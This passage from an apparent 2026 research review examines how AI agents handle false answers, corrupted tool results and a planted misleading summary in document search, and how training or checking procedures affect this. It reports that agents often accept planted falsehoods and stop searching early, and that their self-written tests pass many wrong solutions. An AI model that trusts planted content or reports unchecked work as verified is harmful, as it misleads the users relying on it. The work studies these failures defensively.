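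The detector also isn't perfectly strict. In the seven-dress game, Qwen3.5 asked about a high-low hemline and then a straight one, and got an answer both times, although both questions concern the shape of the hem under the detector's own definitions. An audit by Wang and Mahjoubfar also suggests that the Skip rates understate the number of invalid questions. Some repeated questions may therefore have reached the oracle, which would presumably have answered them truthfully. The result of a replay could depend on whether the detector caught the model's attempt to check an answer.

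### Five models, five different tests

The noise test for each model uses only games that the model won with verification. This makes sense for measuring recovery, but it gives each model a different set of games. The sets range from about 194 games down to about 10 at the lowest similarity level.

A model that rarely wins may win mostly in easy galleries, where the target has several distinctive features. Those features also make the target easier to find again after a false answer. A stronger model's wins will include more galleries where the target barely differs from its neighbours, and its recovery rate could be lower for that reason alone.

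The recovery rate also doesn't reflect how often a model wins. Suppose one model wins 190 games and recovers in 40% of its replays, while another wins 10 and recovers in 60%. If each won game is replayed once with one flip, the first model would recover in about 76 replays and the second in about six. Most people would choose the first model, despite its lower recovery rate.

Comparing two models only on galleries that both had won would remove much of this problem, but some sets have about 10 wins, so the overlap might be tiny.

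Small sets also make the averages imprecise. Wang and Mahjoubfar use a macro-average, which gives each of the five similarity levels equal weight however many games it contains. If an agent went from never recovering to always recovering in one game of a ten-game set, that level's rate would rise by 10 points and the overall average by two. Replaying each game five times improves precision only to the extent that the results differ. A rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points if all 50 replays were independent, but 31 points if the five replays of each game always ended the same way.

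The recovery rates of the bottom three models differ by at most 7.5 points, too little to rank them when the sets of games may be this small. The gap of almost 22 points between Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if both models had only ten games at every level and all five replays of each game ended the same way, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. The different sets of games could still account for part of it.

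The equal weighting matters most for Step3-VL. Its low average comes from poor recovery at the lower thresholds, where the galleries are large, and Wang and Mahjoubfar say its recovery wasn't uniformly poor. Its average would probably rise if they counted every game equally instead, since it was strongest at the highest threshold in the March version. Someone who wanted a model to distinguish a few very similar products would learn more from the rate at that threshold than from the average.

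### Easy flips and hard flips

The effect of reversing a random answer depends on the question the model asked, so the treatment differs somewhat between models.

Suppose five dresses remain, all with V-necks, and the model asks whether the hidden dress has a V-neck. The question is useless because the answer must be Yes. When the test reverses that answer to No, it conflicts with all five dresses, so a model that checks the answer against them can detect the error immediately. If two of the five had lacked a V-neck, the same false answer would have left those two as plausible but wrong candidates, and the model would have had no sign of the error until a later answer ruled out both.

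A model that splits the gallery efficiently therefore gets more of the hidden contradictions and fewer of the obvious ones than a model that asks many uninformative questions. Its recovery rate may be lower because it is better at the game without false answers.

A flip in the last answer before the guess may leave a single wrong dress and no contradiction, so the model has to ask for more evidence even though its search appears to be finished. Later answers can expose an earlier flip, but they may do so slowly when the dresses are similar. At a threshold of 0.8, each wrong dress has at least 80% of the target's labelled features, so a truthful answer about one of these features, picked at random, rules out a given wrong dress at most one time in five. A model can rule out dresses faster by asking about features on which the remaining ones differ, but these questions may not test the answer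 that removed the target.

In the March version, Qwen3-VL consistently needed the fewest questions for its verified wins, and in the revision it has the second-highest recovery rate. Shorter games leave more turns after the flip, so Qwen3-VL may recover well partly because it has more chances, rather than because it is more likely to treat answers as possibly wrong. Reporting the recovery rate by the number of turns left would help test this.

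Contradictions are also harder for a model to interpret here than in a number game. If the oracle says that a dress has no belt and the model sees one, the oracle may be wrong, but the model may also have mistaken a seam for a belt. It is often sensible for the model to doubt its own reading of the image, especially since audits found that the oracle's ordinary answers were largely reliable.

Finally, the test has no reported control in which the model replays the same turns without the flip. A model that chooses its words partly at random might lose some of those games anyway, so the 40.9% of replays that Gemma4-31B lost can't all be attributed to the false answer. *PivotOPD* (2026), a study of how agents recover from their own mistakes, did include replays with no intervention, and they reproduced the recorded outcome in all 420 cases.

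### Thinking longer

Wang and Mahjoubfar also compared Gemma4-31B with and without its extended reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem at length before each reply. They did this only at the 0.8 threshold, where the recovery rate was 54.5% with the mode off and 50.0% with it on.

The paper concludes that longer reasoning doesn't automatically improve performance, and the result supports that modest claim. It doesn't establish that reasoning makes the model more gullible, because a difference of 4.5 points near 50% becomes statistically significant only with about 950 independent replays in each mode. With five replays per game, that means about 190 verified wins in each mode, and more if replays of the same game tend to end alike.

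Gemma4-31B also won different galleries in the two modes. If reasoning helped it win some harder galleries, the noise test for that mode would include them, which could lower its recovery rate. A fair comparison would use only the galleries the model won in both modes and reverse the same answer at the same point. Even then, the model would have asked different questions in each mode, so reversing the same answer might be impossible. An alternative would be to give both modes the same recorded opening, including the false answer, and compare how they continue.

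Reasoning could plausibly do harm, because a model that carefully lists which dresses remain after every answer may eliminate the target more consistently than one that relies on an overall impression. Reasoning helps after a false answer only if the model also keeps track of the dresses that almost fit the answers. The recovery rates can't show whether this harm occurred, but the models' written reasoning might.

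### Recovering without noticing

A successful replay doesn't prove that the model detected the false answer. The model may have forgotten that answer, given it little weight, or settled on the target because later answers fitted that dress best. These all count as recoveries, but a model that recovers by forgetting old answers will also forget true ones, and may do badly in a longer game.

The test doesn't measure false distrust either. Every noisy replay contains a false answer, so suspicion is always justified.

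Another design makes it easier to separate detecting an error from revising beliefs. In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the environment openly corrects one earlier observation mid-game, so the model only has to undo the conclusions that depended on it and keep the rest. A model that handled these announced corrections well but recovered from few silent flips in AMIGO would probably be weak mainly at detection. If it did badly on both, it would also have trouble revising its beliefs.

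*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) gives the agent more help with detection. Its agent answers multiple-choice questions about an image by questioning a vision-language model, whose replies come with a confidence score. One baseline prompt tells the agent to start with equal probabilities for all options, update them after each reply, and aim for at least 90% confidence before answering. It also tells the agent to cross-check low-confidence replies and not to rely too heavily on early questions.

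An AMIGO model gets none of this advice about probabilities, and the flipped answer looks as certain as any other. An agent that has learned to check only replies marked as doubtful would have no cue to check the flipped one.

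## Wrong tool results and misleading sources, July to October 2026

A model playing AMIGO may not ask the same question twice, but most working agents can check a result by calling a tool again, opening the table behind a summary, or doing the calculation themselves. Between July and October 2026, several groups tested whether agents make these checks when a result is plausible but false, and whether checking leads them to the right answer.

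### The broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this kind, in which a broken calculator gave each model false answers to 300 generated arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7). The calculator changed a digit, added or dropped digits, or reversed the sign. If the right answer was 25, the model might receive 21, 205 or −25.

The five models tended to copy the false result and invent a justification for it. With the broken calculator, their accuracy was up to 47% below their best without a tool. But GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 coped with reversed signs, which are easy to spot.

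A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped some models a lot. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 had less room to improve and went from 86% to 89%. Adding a confidence score or a checklist to the prompt helped little more, and sometimes did worse than the warning alone. This is surprising because both contained clues that a real user wouldn't have. Sun and colleagues calculated the confidence score from the difference between the false answer and the true one, and their checklist named the faults they had introduced.

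These models had their own arithmetic as a second source of evidence. An agent that looks up a stock level or a delivery date cannot work out the answer itself, so it has to find another source.

### Open and hidden failures

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested longer jobs, in which an agent chains calls to several simulated tools. It might look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks at four levels of difficulty. At all but the lowest level, the agent can replace a faulty tool with another tool or sequence of tools that does the same job.

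An open failure produces an error message, while a hidden failure produces a normal-looking reply with false content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind can be transient or permanent. A transient failure affects only the first call, so a second call returns the correct result. If the failure is permanent, the agent has to switch to another tool, or stop if there isn't one. The failure affects whichever equivalent tool the agent tries first, and the others keep working.

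The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by four of the nine models, with and without a prompt that alerts the agent to possible failures.

| Model | No failure | Open, transient | Open, permanent | Hidden, transient | Hidden, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| with the alert | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
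| with the alert | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| with the alert | 55.5 | 44.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| with the alert | 44.5 | 48.8 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Hidden transient failures are the easiest to fix, since the agent only has to repeat the call. Without the alert, all four models still completed fewer than 10% of these tasks, because no error message prompted the agents to try again. Visible failures did more damage in AgentNoiseBench, but here agents can fix the failure, so it matters much more whether they can tell that a call has failed.

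Zhu and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor better prompts solve the problem. Their figures support a weaker claim about prompts, that their benefit depends on the model. The alert reduced the points Gemini 3.1 Pro lost to hidden transient failures from 64.5 to 25.5, but lowered its score by 2.5 points when nothing was wrong. It had no effect on MiniMax-M2.7's losses from those failures.

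### One false summary among true records

Research agents search through documents instead of calling a chain of tools, and a false document can mislead them much as a wrong tool result can mislead other agents. *DRNoise* (2026), a benchmark from July, has 100 questions whose answers do not appear in any single true document. One question asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to match supplier numbers to names, look up certificate expiry dates, and compare scheduled arrivals with actual ones. A second set of records, from accounts and gate logs, leads to the same supplier, Brindle Components.

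The noisy version adds one document, a short review in a trade publication that names Orison Fabrication instead. The question stays the same, and so do the true records, which refute the review. The designers wrote the tasks by hand and checked that each has only one right answer. They mixed the records and the false summaries into a large shared collection of unrelated documents.

The table shows average accuracy over three runs. The last column gives the share of tasks that a model solved without the false document but answered with the planted falsehood when the document was present.

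| Model | Clean | Noisy | Solved tasks lost to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

These agents all ran in the same simple program, which alternates between reasoning and searching. When GPT-5.4 ran in MiroFlow, a different research-agent program, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 22.0%. The problem therefore occurs in both programs, but the MiroFlow figures come from a single run with a different search budget, so they don't show which program is more robust.

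GPT-5.4 also searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1. It retrieved a complete set of the records needed for the answer in 16 tasks, down from 45. In all 100 noisy runs it retrieved the false summary and at least one true record, so it usually stopped after finding only some of the true records. However, it could often work out the answer from a partial set, since it solved 81 tasks in the clean runs with only 45 complete sets.

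GPT-5.4 could weigh the evidence when it had all of it. When the designers gave it all the records directly, along with the false summary, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. Most of its failures therefore seem to come from stopping too early.

*DRNoise* includes a mathematical model of this. Suppose an agent needs to make m steps of progress to refute the false claim. Before each search it stops with probability s, and each search it does make advances it one step with probability p. If it may search as often as it likes, the probability that it reaches the refutation before stopping is

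[(1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p)]^m.

If an agent has a 20% chance of stopping and a 50% chance of progress per search, it completes each step with probability 2/3 and three steps with probability 30%. A larger search budget can't raise this figure, because the agent stops of its own accord. To do better, it has to stop less readily or search better. The paper doesn't estimate either probability for any real agent, so the formula shows how a competent agent could fail this way but not how much of the measured drop this explains.

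The apparent source of the false claim made some difference. GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer on 84.0% of the tasks it had solved when the claim came from a trade publication, and on 82.7% when it was presented as an official audit report. The rate was 54.3% when the claim came from a hedged, anonymous forum post.

The clean version contains no summary, so an agent that rejected every summary would do very well in the main test, even though it would be a poor researcher. In one variant, the designers replaced one set of records with a true summary, a report that stated the right answer. GPT-5.4 then answered 63 questions correctly instead of 12, but it still gave the planted answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had originally solved.

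### Telling the agent to verify

As a remedy, *DRNoise* tried three versions of an instruction telling GPT-5.4 to check its answer. The baseline for this comparison is 12%, from a single run, rather than the 15.7% average of three runs.

| Instruction | Right answers out of 100 | Solved tasks lost to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| Make sure the retrieved documents support the answer, and keep searching | 28 | 69.1% |
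| Check any answer stated in a summary against the records, and trust the records if they conflict | 67 | 19.8% |
| Cite at least two independent records, and trust records over summaries | 64 | 21.0% |

The general instruction is to check whether the retrieved documents support the answer. Because the false summary supports the false answer, an agent could follow this instruction by rereading the summary. The more specific instructions avoid this problem by identifying which kind of document to doubt and which kind to check it against.

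*DRNoise* rightly describes the specific instructions as probes rather than a defence, because their writers knew where the falsehood was. The instructions show that GPT-5.4 can do the work when it has the right guidance, but a user rarely knows in advance which source is wrong. In a setting where the records were out of date and the summary corrected them, an agent with these instructions would reject the better source.

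### A second attempt as the control

An instruction to check usually also gives the agent another chance to use the tools. If only one tool result was false, that chance alone may be enough to correct the error. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the extra chance.

The ToxicBench benchmark asks agents to analyse small tables. A hidden program lets each tool run normally, then alters its reply before the agent reads it. For example, an agent may look up which store had the highest revenue. The table lists Store B with $450,000, but the altered reply gives that amount for Store A. The amount is plausible and the table stays correct, so the agent can find the error only by checking which store the amount belongs to. Across three agent frameworks running a GPT model, false replies lowered success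 by 26 to 39 points.

Tao and Yin then compared four procedures on 118 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In every procedure the hidden program falsified at most one reply.

| Procedure | Success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% |
| A second attempt that checks the first answer | 90% |
| The same, with a checklist of likely errors for both attempts | 97% |

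Neither checking procedure showed a benefit over two ordinary attempts, which is the proper comparison. If the agent receives the false reply in the first of two separate attempts, it receives only true ones in the second, and it succeeds without knowing its first answer or being told to be suspicious. The checklist procedure scored 8 points higher than a single attempt, and comparing only those two would make careful checking look responsible for the gain.

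In the table, checking the first answer scores lower than ignoring it, perhaps because the agent anchors on that answer. However, an audit by human raters makes it doubtful that checking is worse. The audit covered 20 tasks, ten of them new and not among the 118. When a reply was falsified, the automatic scorer gave the checking procedure 80% on these tasks, but the raters judged all 20 answers correct. The scorer probably marks some correct answers wrong because they discuss a false claim before correcting it.

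Even a plain second attempt has a price. The two-attempt procedure took 36 seconds on average, compared with 17 for one attempt.

### Four checking policies

In *When Tools Lie* (October 2026), Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi asked whether it matters if checking is compulsory or optional. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 mathematics problems, with tools such as a calculator and an equation solver. A hidden program corrupted at most one tool result per run, usually the first.

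The agents worked under four policies. One had no checking step. Another required the agent to reconsider its reasoning and tool use before finalizing its answer. The other two let the agent decide whether to use a checker. In one, the checker was a fresh copy of the model that saw only the problem and the disputed result. In the other, it was a tool that tested the result by a different calculation, such as substituting a root back into its equation.

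| Policy | Haiku, one false result | Sonnet, one false result | Runs with any check | False distrust, per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking step | 72.4% (21/29) | 81.5% (22/27) | not reported | not applicable |
| Compulsory review | 100% (28/28) | 100% (27/27) | 50 of 55 | 1 of 31 |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% (23/29) | 80.0% (20/25) | 37 of 54 | 0 of 31 |
| Optional different calculation | 79.3% (23/29) | 84.6% (22/26) | 41 of 55 | 0 of 31 |

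The optional checkers barely helped, mainly because the agents rarely used them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 runs and the different calculation in 19 of 55. The agents made most of the checks in the table by themselves, for instance by repeating a calculation. Under the two optional policies, the agents got the right answer in 76 of the 78 runs that included any check and in 12 of the 31 that didn't.

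This doesn't prove that the other runs would have succeeded with more checking, because agents may check mainly when an error is obvious. In one run, the tool returned 88/5 for 2x² − 2 when x is 3. That expression can't equal a fraction when x is a whole number, and the agent quickly worked out that the answer should be 16.

The perfect score for compulsory review should also be compared with an ordinary second attempt, the control Tao and Yin used, but the study did not include one. In 11 of the 55 runs with compulsory review, the agent repeated the call and received the true value. In another five it made no further call and still answered correctly, which suggests that the models could do some of these problems without the tool. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi acknowledge that the result may not carry over to harder problems or to a tool that stays broken.

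The false-distrust figures are useful because few of these studies measure how often an agent rejects a correct result, but 31 problems are too few to estimate the rate precisely. One case in 31 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, and none in 31 with a rate of up to about 11%. An agent that rarely checks also has few occasions to reject a correct result, so the zeros for the optional policies are not evidence of better judgment. The rejections under compulsory review did not reduce accuracy.

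### Evidence from another source

A second call doesn't help when the error is persistent, because it returns the same falsehood. Tao and Yin ran 1,572 trials in which the hidden program could alter several replies. In 101 of them, the agent made a relevant check after the first false reply and still gave the false answer. In 78 of the 101, every such check also returned false data. In the other 23, at least one check returned an unaltered reply, but the scoring program could find the right answer in only one of them. So most of these agents had checked without finding a better answer.

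A smaller experiment shows that the result can depend completely on what the check returns. Tao and Yin took 24 questions about public data on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a false figure, which it accepted every time. They then had it either review its answer or start again without seeing it, twice per question. Either way, it received a fresh result from the same query.

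| Second result | Right after a review | Right after starting again |
|---|---|---|
| True | 47 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| False again | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The agent could have found the correct figure by dividing a total by a count or by reading the original rows, because the hidden program did not interfere with those queries. The prompt also warned that tool outputs might be inaccurate. The agent made no successful query of this kind in any of the 96 runs where it received the false figure again.

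The same experiment included a milder fault. Each tool result gave its figure in three formats. When the program changed only one of the three, the agent answered 20 of the 24 questions correctly, compared with none when all three were false. The agent could usually handle a contradiction within a tool result, but it didn't look for contradictions on its own.

Having a second model check the result doesn't help if that model reads the same text. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant that searches the archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The archive has 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool returned only the first 20. Its output began "Found 20 document(s)" and didn't mention the limit. The tool worked as designed, but an agent couldn't tell from the output that anything was missing.

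Jeffries wrote false answers, such as the claim that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from that year, and had three models judge whether the tool's output supported each one. The models accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments when the output used the original kind of wording, and rejected them in all 90 when it stated the missing facts. The tests covered three kinds of missing facts: how much text the tool had searched, how many results it had left out, and whether a page number was only an estimate.

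The agents' answers also improved. The share of answers with unsupported claims fell from 100% to 8% for the extent of the search, from 62% to 0% for the number of results, and from 100% to 20% for estimates. The new wording also included advice on how to treat the result, so some of this improvement may come from that advice rather than from the added facts.

What the second model has to decide also matters. In a further test, Jeffries had two models judge each of 46 false answers that agents had written. The table shows how many of the 92 verdicts accepted the false answer.

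| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 | 56 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 | 0 |

A verifier that only compares an answer with the tool's output will pass an answer that repeats the tool's mistake. Asking the verifier whether the answer is correct doesn't fix this unless it has information beyond that output.

### Acting on what a check finds

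Agents and verifiers can make mistakes even when they have good evidence. Jeffries tested a fourth fault, involving an archive's separate numbers for documents and scanned pages. Users asked for a scan number when the tool's output contained only a document number. Even when the output labelled it as a document number, 94% of the agents' answers contained an unsupported claim, usually that the document number was a scan number. The agents correctly said that the output contained no scan number in only 7 of 120 answers. The label hardly helped the verifiers either, as they accepted 14 of 30 false answers instead of 18.

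Some research agents failed in a similar way. In two of the three failed runs that *DRNoise* examines in detail, the agent gave the planted answer after receiving records that refuted it. The three runs were selected, so they can't show how common this failure is.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, and measured the gap between finding an error and fixing it. The possible errors were in the agents' own first solutions, not in anything the researchers falsified, and the agents wrote and ran their own tests to check for them.

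Luo and colleagues used language models to find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. They then rebuilt the computer's state at that point and ran the benchmark's official grader, which showed whether the solution was right when the agent checked it.

| Measure | Average of ten agents |
|---|---|
| Agent checks its first complete solution | 99.5% |
| Check finds an error when the solution is wrong | 61.4% |
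| Solution is wrong when the check reports an error | 92.7% |
| Solution is right when the check reports no error | 51.5% |
| Agent repairs an error that it correctly detected | 49.4% |

The checks caught about three in five wrong solutions, and the agents repaired about half of those, or about 30% of all wrong solutions. The repair rate ranged from 24% for the weakest agent to 76% for the strongest.

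A passed check was weak evidence that the solution was right. The averages imply that about 31 in 100 first solutions were right. About 28 of those passed, but so did about 27 of the 69 wrong ones, so roughly half of the solutions that passed were wrong. One likely reason is that an agent that has misunderstood the task will write a test with the same misunderstanding. Running the program on realistic input can expose the mistake. In one example, an agent had written a script that waits for a database to start. When the agent ran it on a full database address, an error message showed that the script was using the server's address as the database's name. The agent then replaced the faulty part.

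Across the ten agents, the repair rate correlated with final accuracy at 0.98. The correlation is high partly because a repaired solution counts as a success in both figures. The 99.5% may also be slightly too high, since the first complete solution may have been a draft that the agent intended to test and improve anyway.

Even so, these agents checked their own work far more readily than other agents questioned information they were given. In Xu and colleagues' audit, agents expressed no doubt in 27 of 30 failed runs.

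How hard an error is to repair depends on where it occurs. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi also had agents that explicitly detected a false tool result restart the problem, and all 81 graded attempts succeeded. Restarting clears a single bad result if the tool is working again. It would help much less if the agent had misread the task, because the agent would probably misread it again.

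## Training and procedures that raise tolerance, May to November 2026

Telling an agent to check its sources works best when the person writing the instruction already knows which source is wrong. Several groups therefore tried to build in tolerance for noise beforehand, by training the model or adding a fixed checking procedure around it. Any improvement is much more useful if it carries over to noise the agent didn't encounter in training.

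### Practice in noisy environments

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes NoisyAgent, a method that adds noise to reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts each task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that score above average. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Another model supplied the noise. Before a task began, it made the simulated user vague, inconsistent or long-winded. During the task, it replaced some tool results with errors, cut-off replies, misleading content or clutter.

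Training starts with clean attempts only. Whenever the success rate of noisy attempts is within 5 percentage points of the clean rate, the program makes the noise harsher and raises the share of noisy attempts, up to half. It compares noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts, so if three quarters of the clean attempts succeed but only a quarter of the noisy ones do, a noisy success gets three times as much credit as a clean one.

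The table shows average success over six kinds of customer-service, delivery and travel task. "Clean training" means the same learning algorithm without the noise.

| Model and training | Clean test | Noisy test | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 19.3% | 14.9% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean training | 28.6% | 22.1% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, noisy training | 29.9% | 25.9% | 14% |
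| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 28.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B, clean training | 35.9% | 27.5% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B, noisy training | 37.7% | 32.1% | 15% |

Clean training made the agents better at everything but hardly changed the share of their score they lost to noise. Noisy training cut that share by about two fifths, and clean scores also rose slightly.

The method depended on mixing clean and noisy attempts during training. When every training attempt was noisy, the smaller model solved 13.3% of noisy delivery tasks, compared with 16.0% after clean training and 21.5% with the full method. Gradually increasing the difficulty mattered much less, if at all. With fixed difficulty, the model solved 20.0%, or six fewer successes in 400 attempts than with the full method.

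These gains are weak evidence that the training helps with unfamiliar noise. The noisy test, AgentNoiseBench, uses nearly the same kinds of noise as the training, and eight of the twelve people who wrote NoisyAgent also worked on that benchmark. According to NoisyAgent's appendix, the training and test tasks also came from the same two benchmarks, τ²-Bench and VitaBench.

### Learning from other agents' failures

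Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, kept their training noise separate from the test. They ran agents on nine other public benchmarks and collected 24,510 error messages from tools, such as "server unavailable", "permission denied" and "timeout". They then built 557 simulated services and made each tool reply fail with 20% probability.

Nine models of different sizes attempted tasks in these services. An analysing model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 short rules. For an online table service, one rule is to update a record only after finding an exact match, then reread it to confirm the change.

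The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 54,000 successful runs of its own. Some were ordinary successes. In others, the model was shown the relevant rule and either resumed just before its first mistake or restarted the whole task. In the rest, a simulated user corrected the model. The researchers deleted the rule from the stored examples, so the model had to learn to act on it without seeing it. Some of the simulated users' corrections were deliberately wrong, to discourage the model from obeying blindly.

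A final round of reinforcement learning made a quarter of the attempts noisy and gave more weight to steps that were more likely with the rule in view than without it.

Agent-Reflex scored 29.1% on AgentNoiseBench, against 25.9% for the NoisyAgent model of the same size. Both scores are low compared with GPT-5.2's 55.8%. Agent-Reflex beat NoisyAgent only on the τ²-Bench half, where it scored 45.9% against 37.6%. On the VitaBench half it scored 12.3% against NoisyAgent's 14.2%.

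The comparison also favors NoisyAgent in two ways, so Agent-Reflex's real lead may be larger than 3.2 points. Dong and colleagues copied the 25.9% from the NoisyAgent paper, which counts every success, but scored their own agent with AgentNoiseBench's stricter measure, which excludes runs where noise led the agent off course. NoisyAgent was also trained on the tested domains.

They also conclude that the gains come from repair rather than mere tolerance. The measure can't show this, because it also excludes runs that recovered. It shows only that noise derailed Agent-Reflex less often, in 28.5% of runs compared with 56.1% for the untrained model.

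### A habit of checking?

The Agent-Reflex results are the best evidence that training carries over to new kinds of noise. The faults used in training all came from error messages, but Agent-Reflex's largest lead on tool noise was for misleading content, which comes with no error message. It scored 39% above the average of the three agents compared on that type of noise.

But Agent-Reflex had become a much better agent in general, and a better agent would score higher under most kinds of noise anyway. The table gives success rates on τ²-Bench. EnvScaler is a competing model of the same size that was trained in many clean environments.

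| Agent | Clean | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 14.1% | 26.2% |
| EnvScaler | 37.9% | 20.8% | 33.4% |
| Agent-Reflex | 62.1% | 38.4% | 53.4% |

Tool noise cut the untrained model's clean score by 46% and Agent-Reflex's by 38%. If Agent-Reflex had also lost 46%, it would have scored 33.4% under tool noise. By this rough estimate, about 19 points of its 24-point gain under tool noise come from general improvement and about five from better tolerance of noise. Under user noise, Agent-Reflex lost a larger share of its clean score than the untrained model did.

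NoisyAgent's training seems to have taught the model to persist with tasks more than to question results. In noisy retail tasks, the untrained 8B model made 13.9 tool calls per task and the noise-trained one made 11.4. A model that had learned to verify results by calling tools again would probably make more calls, although fewer pointless retries could hide some extra checks. In one example, both models found the keyboard and mouse that a customer wanted to return, but the untrained model then started recommending desk lamps, while the trained one processed the returns. In 78% of the 23 tasks that only the trained model solved, Chen and colleagues found that the untrained model gathered the facts but never took the decisive action.

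NoisyAgent's skills may not transfer well to other tests, even without noise. When Dong and colleagues rebuilt it, their version improved greatly on τ²-Bench but did worse than the untrained model on two other tests of tool use, scoring 35.6% against 40.4% on BFCL and 52.0% against 54.0% on ACEBench. A rival group's reconstruction may be imperfect, but these results are consistent with narrow adaptation.

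The evidence for adaptation is stronger for NoisyAgent than for Agent-Reflex, but neither paper shows that agents learn a general habit of checking. Showing that would require training a model with one kind of noise left out, testing it on that kind, and measuring how often it checks and how often it distrusts correct answers.

### A questioner trained on truthful answers

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) takes another approach, training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate a small program that keeps probabilities and asks the question expected to give the most information. The tasks were to decode hidden logic circuits, learn a user's taste in films from comparisons, and find a secret word among 40.

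One version of the model learned to copy only the program's questions and final answers. The other also learned to write down what the program had inferred at each step: the probability of each unknown circuit output, the estimated weight the user gives each feature of a film, or the words still possible.

| Result | Untrained | Copies actions only | Also writes beliefs | Teacher program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
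| Circuits fully decoded | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Average guesses to find the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Writing beliefs made little difference for circuits, because the replies already contain most of the answer, but it mattered for films. The model that copied only actions asked fairly useful questions but couldn't work out the best film from the answers, much like the smaller models in Battleship.

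The oracles in this study followed fixed rules and always gave the same answer to the same question, so their answers contained no noise. The teacher program treated answers about films as slightly uncertain, but only because its calculation method required it. As a result, it repeated an already answered comparison on 6% of turns and gained no new information from the reply.

Nothing in its training therefore taught the model to doubt an answer, and its rare failures show how a false one might affect it. In about 2% of word games, it wrongly crossed out the secret word. It then repeated one guess until the game ended, because the teacher's games included no examples of restoring a deleted candidate.

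The skill didn't transfer between tasks either. When Li and colleagues trained the model on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, it did no better than the untrained model, and in one case it did worse. They trained only one model per condition, but the result suggests that a questioner trained this way is unlikely to cope with false answers that weren't in its training.

### Bad lessons from ordinary noise

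Some agents learn without any change to the model. After each batch of tasks, they write rules for themselves, called skills, and read them before later tasks. An agent that misreads one noisy result can turn the mistake into a rule and repeat it when the noise is gone.

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, measured this with three methods for writing skills, two models and six benchmarks. They added everyday noise while the agents were learning, then froze the skills and tested them on new tasks without noise. The table shows averages across the six combinations of method and model.

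| Noise during learning | Score on clean tests | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| No learning at all | 66.3% | |
| None | 71.1% | 100% |
| Irrelevant or misleading remarks in the request | 68.3% | 42.1% |
| Outdated or similar-looking material beside the true evidence | 67.5% | 25.5% |
| Gaps in the record of what the agent did | 68.0% | 34.4% |
| Some results attached to the wrong attempt | 68.0% | 35.5% |

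The last two kinds of noise changed only the account the agent learned from, not its work or its score, yet they removed almost two thirds of the benefit. In a check on spreadsheet tasks, only 15% to 21% of results were attached to the wrong attempt.

Training agents with noise on spreadsheet tasks did not make them better at handling it. When the test contained distracting evidence, an agent that had learned from clean experience scored 78.8%, one that had learned amid the same distraction scored 70.0%, and one with no skills scored 82.5%. The pattern was the same for noisy requests. These results come from one method on one benchmark, so the size of the effect may not generalize.

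The result fits the NoisyAgent run in which every attempt was noisy and the model ended up worse than after clean training. It seems to contradict the successful version of NoisyAgent, but that version kept at least half of its attempts clean and learned from a separate grader's scores. The skill-writing agents instead had to explain success or failure in words, and a wrong explanation can become a lasting rule.

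### Three checks before a belief changes

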